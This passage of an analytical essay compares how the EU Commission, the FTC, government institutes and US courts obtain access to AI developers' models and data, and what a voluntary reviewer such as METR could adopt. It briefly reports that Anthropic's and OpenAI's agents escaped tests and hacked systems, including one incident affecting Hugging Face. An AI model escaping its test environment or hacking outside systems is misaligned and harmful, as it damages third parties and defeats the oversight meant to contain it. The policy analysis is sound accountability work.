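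These advisers can't be employees of the developer. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it ends, they must tell the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have the documents. This requirement is easier for a specialist to accept than a ban on competing work.

The Commission may require anyone who wants to keep part of a document secret to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every cut. If they don't, it can treat the information as not confidential. Under METR's redaction summary statement, a report need only mention the cuts that matter to its conclusions. The Commission's procedure lets someone other than the developer see how much is missing and decide whether the reasons are good enough.

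### What the Code of Practice leaves open

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, rather than the Commission's own powers, sets out how much access a developer should give private reviewers. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, developers should have outside evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

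The Code calls for "appropriate" access and gives examples, such as a version of the model with few safeguards, but it doesn't specify which kind of access each evaluation needs. The regulation's list of possible kinds of access doesn't settle this either, because it applies only to the Commission and also requires access to be appropriate. The Commission decides what "appropriate" means for its own evaluations, while the developer usually decides in a voluntary review.

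The Code is more specific about insider threats. Developers are to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and review at least every six months who is authorised. They should also limit how many people can reach the weights through less protected routes, but the Code sets no maximum. Like the developers' own policies, it focuses on weights rather than transcripts or reviewers' questions.

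### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

By early December 2026, the European Commission had confirmed only that it had sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month over hacking by both companies' agents during tests, though the decision could slip to January.

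The European Commission's requests to Anthropic and OpenAI covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had the answers by 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since.

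None of these accounts mentions a demand for access to a model, so the deeper powers remain untested in this case. Punto Informatico reports that some lawyers also dispute whether those powers apply, because they think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

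METR couldn't query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. If the official's reading is correct, the Commission might be able to order OpenAI to give the Commission's experts access to that model. If the lawyers are right, the Commission couldn't demand access to the models that outsiders know least about.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, the agency confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also sought marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives at both companies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following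 safety failures*.

Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Such demands normally require people to answer questions from FTC investigators, although CBS News described possible testimony before Congress.

These subpoenas are civil investigative demands. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow one. If the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The company's staff and lawyers collect the documents and send copies, so they see the material before the agency does, as in a voluntary review.

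Federal law generally forbids the FTC from showing material it has obtained this way to outsiders without the company's consent, and exempts the material from public records requests. However, the agency can use the documents in legal proceedings, give them to Congress, and share them with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential. A developer therefore can't be sure that the material will stay within the FTC.

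The FTC also plans to send demands to other organisations. Neither report names them, but a reviewer that still holds a developer's transcripts would be an obvious source of evidence. A confidentiality agreement wouldn't normally excuse it from complying. Reviewers can limit what they might have to hand over by routinely deleting files they no longer need, but they have to stop deleting relevant ones once they expect an investigation.

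### Testing by government institutes

Some government access is voluntary. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests developers' unreleased models by agreement.

These arrangements are voluntary, so the institutes have to negotiate for access much as METR does, and the agreements don't give them the Commission's power to fine a developer that refuses. But the testers are public employees, and in Britain the Official Secrets Act can apply to them, so developers have more protection against leaks than a private contract would give them.

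### Inspecting OpenAI's training data

Courts have produced the most detailed public rules for letting a developer's opponents inspect its confidential information. Newspapers and authors are suing OpenAI for copying their work to train its models, and they needed to see the training data to find out what the company had copied. In 2024, lawyers for a group of authors that included Sarah Silverman agreed with OpenAI on terms for inspecting the data at its San Francisco offices. Futurism reported that this was the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see its training data. A federal magistrate judge in California adopted the terms, which required a secure room and a computer with no connection to the internet or any other network, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

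The parties to the newspapers' case in New York agreed on similar rules, and the judge approved them. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2024) placed the inspection at OpenAI's offices or another secure location of OpenAI's choice. The laptop there had to connect to a second computer that held the data, but it could not reach any unauthorised machine. The room was open from 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, and the plaintiffs could arrange to leave automated searches running overnight.

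The plaintiffs chose their own lawyers and experts to inspect the data, but the order restricted who could qualify. It classified the data as "attorneys' eyes only", the strictest label in many commercial lawsuits. This label usually restricts material to outside lawyers, independent experts and court staff, so that a company's managers can't use an opponent's secrets in their own business. Each inspector had to qualify under the label, sign a confidentiality agreement and appear on a list sent to OpenAI at least five business days before their first visit. Inspectors also had to show photo identification and sign a daily log of when they entered and left.

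The rules for notes and copies were strict:

- Visitors could not bring phones, cameras, drives or their own computers into the room. They typed their notes on a separate computer and copied them out at the end of the day while OpenAI's side watched.
- The notes could include statistics, such as the number of matches for an article, but no training data. Encrypted notes were forbidden.
- A visitor who needed an extract for a court filing saved it in a special folder with its exact location in the data. OpenAI then had seven business days to hand over a copy or object.
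- If OpenAI objected, the two sides had to discuss the matter within three business days. If they still disagreed, the plaintiffs could go to the judge.

The order let OpenAI watch the visitors only from outside the room, and only to make sure that nobody recorded, copied or transmitted the data. OpenAI also had to provide a nearby room with internet access where it couldn't monitor them. These rules protected the visitors' conversations better than their searches, because OpenAI ran the computers and the order didn't expressly forbid it to record what the visitors typed. Each request for a copy also showed OpenAI what its opponents had found useful.

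Other inspections follow the same pattern. *Stipulation and Order re* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, applied almost identical rules to data that Microsoft held. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Debevoise, describes an order that required an AI developer to produce a training dataset and told the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal. Sealing the protocol makes it harder to attack but prevents other developers and reviewers from learning from it.

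### The lost search results

OpenAI gave the newspapers suing it two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on OpenAI's hardware. On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased all the newspapers' programs and search results on one of them, according to a letter from the newspapers' lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The lawyers had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

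OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* gives a different account, saying that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the plaintiffs had wrongly used to store their searches. According to OpenAI, no actual data was lost, and the plaintiffs only had to run the searches again.

The parties mainly disagree about who was at fault and how much the loss mattered. On either account, a change that OpenAI made to its own machine left the plaintiffs without usable results. The ban on taking training data out of the room, which was meant to prevent leaks, made an ordinary technical mistake more damaging because the plaintiffs couldn't keep an outside backup of any results that contained that data.

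The loss of the plaintiffs' work didn't require bad faith, and a promise to cooperate wouldn't have prevented it. A second drive in the same room, which OpenAI could not change without the plaintiffs' agreement, would have protected the work without letting any data out.

The plaintiffs had other complaints about depending on OpenAI's tools. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, software that OpenAI refused to install and searches that it shut down. More seriously, they accuse OpenAI of telling the court that it couldn't search the training data efficiently when it had already searched for their articles. If that is true, much of the inspection was unnecessary. The public version of the motion leaves out much of the testimony behind the accusation, so outsiders can't easily judge it. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces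 sanctions bid* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false". In August, OpenAI asked the judge to reject the motion and denied misrepresenting its ability to search, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

### How a judge changes the bargaining

The newspapers suing OpenAI could take their disputes to a judge with the power to give it orders. When OpenAI produced a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, it used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. The judge said this was over a thousand for each of 15.4 million conversations and, according to the News Plaintiffs, called the result unusable. OpenAI says that it removed personal information to protect its users. METR could publicly report that a developer had cut too much, but it could not turn to anyone with the power to overrule the developer.

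The judge also ordered OpenAI to make a witness available for more questioning because he had been badly prepared the first time. In March 2026 she ordered it to hand over 88 million more records of ChatGPT's outputs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). None of the voluntary reviews described so far included an executive's journal.

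This power is slow and expensive to use. The Times first asked for documents about the training data in February 2024, and the inspection order came more than seven months later. By contrast, METR began work at OpenAI the day after it published its proposal for such investigations. The newspapers say they had needed at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences by July 2026. The Times alone had spent more than $28 million on its legal fight with AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reported.

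| | Who picks the people | Who controls the room and the tools | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model evaluation | The Commission, though the developer can object to an expert | The developer provides access on terms that the Commission sets | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| FTC investigation | The FTC assigns its own investigators | The developer collects the documents, then the FTC keeps the copies | The FTC at first, then a federal court if the company refuses to comply |
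| New York inspection of training data | The plaintiffs, within the limits of the court's confidentiality rules | OpenAI, within the limits of the order | The judge, if the two sides can't agree |

The inspected company has the most control over the tools in the New York case, where an independent judge was available from the start. The judge could punish misconduct only after somebody had noticed and proved it. The Commission has more control over the technical conditions, but it is also the investigator and makes the first decision on most objections, so a developer might reasonably prefer a judge.

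None of these regimes sets a numerical limit on the people with access. The EU's "limited number" of outside advisers comes closest, but it applies to the accused developer's side, not the Commission's. The New York log includes visitors but not the OpenAI employees who prepared the data or kept the machines running.

### What a voluntary review could adopt

The daily log would be the easiest feature to copy. A developer could extend it to its own staff by recording everyone who handles the review's files, including engineers, lawyers and executives. The log would then show how many people had access, which the published reviews do not report, and it would cost almost nothing.

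A contract could also set deadlines for answering requests. The court's timetable is much too slow for this, since seven business days is longer than METR's whole stay at OpenAI. A short review would need answers within hours, with a written reason for each refusal.

The reviewer should control the storage for its own work, even if the storage stays in the developer's building. The developer could hold one key and the reviewer another, so that neither could remove or erase the results alone. An unmonitored room nearby would also help, because reviewers need somewhere to discuss their suspicions. The EU's requirement to describe each redaction would suit reports with a few dozen redactions, although the descriptions must not reveal what the developer removed.

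The independent decision-maker is the hardest part to reproduce. The two sides could name one in the contract, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, and agree to accept their rulings on access and redactions. This would give two more people access to the disputed material, but they might not need to see anything else. It would also have helped with the main complaint about OpenAI's terms for METR, that the company under review had set them.

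A developer can still refuse to sign such a contract. But once it has signed, it can't change the rules when the reviewer finds something embarrassing, and the reviewer could go to court if the developer tried.
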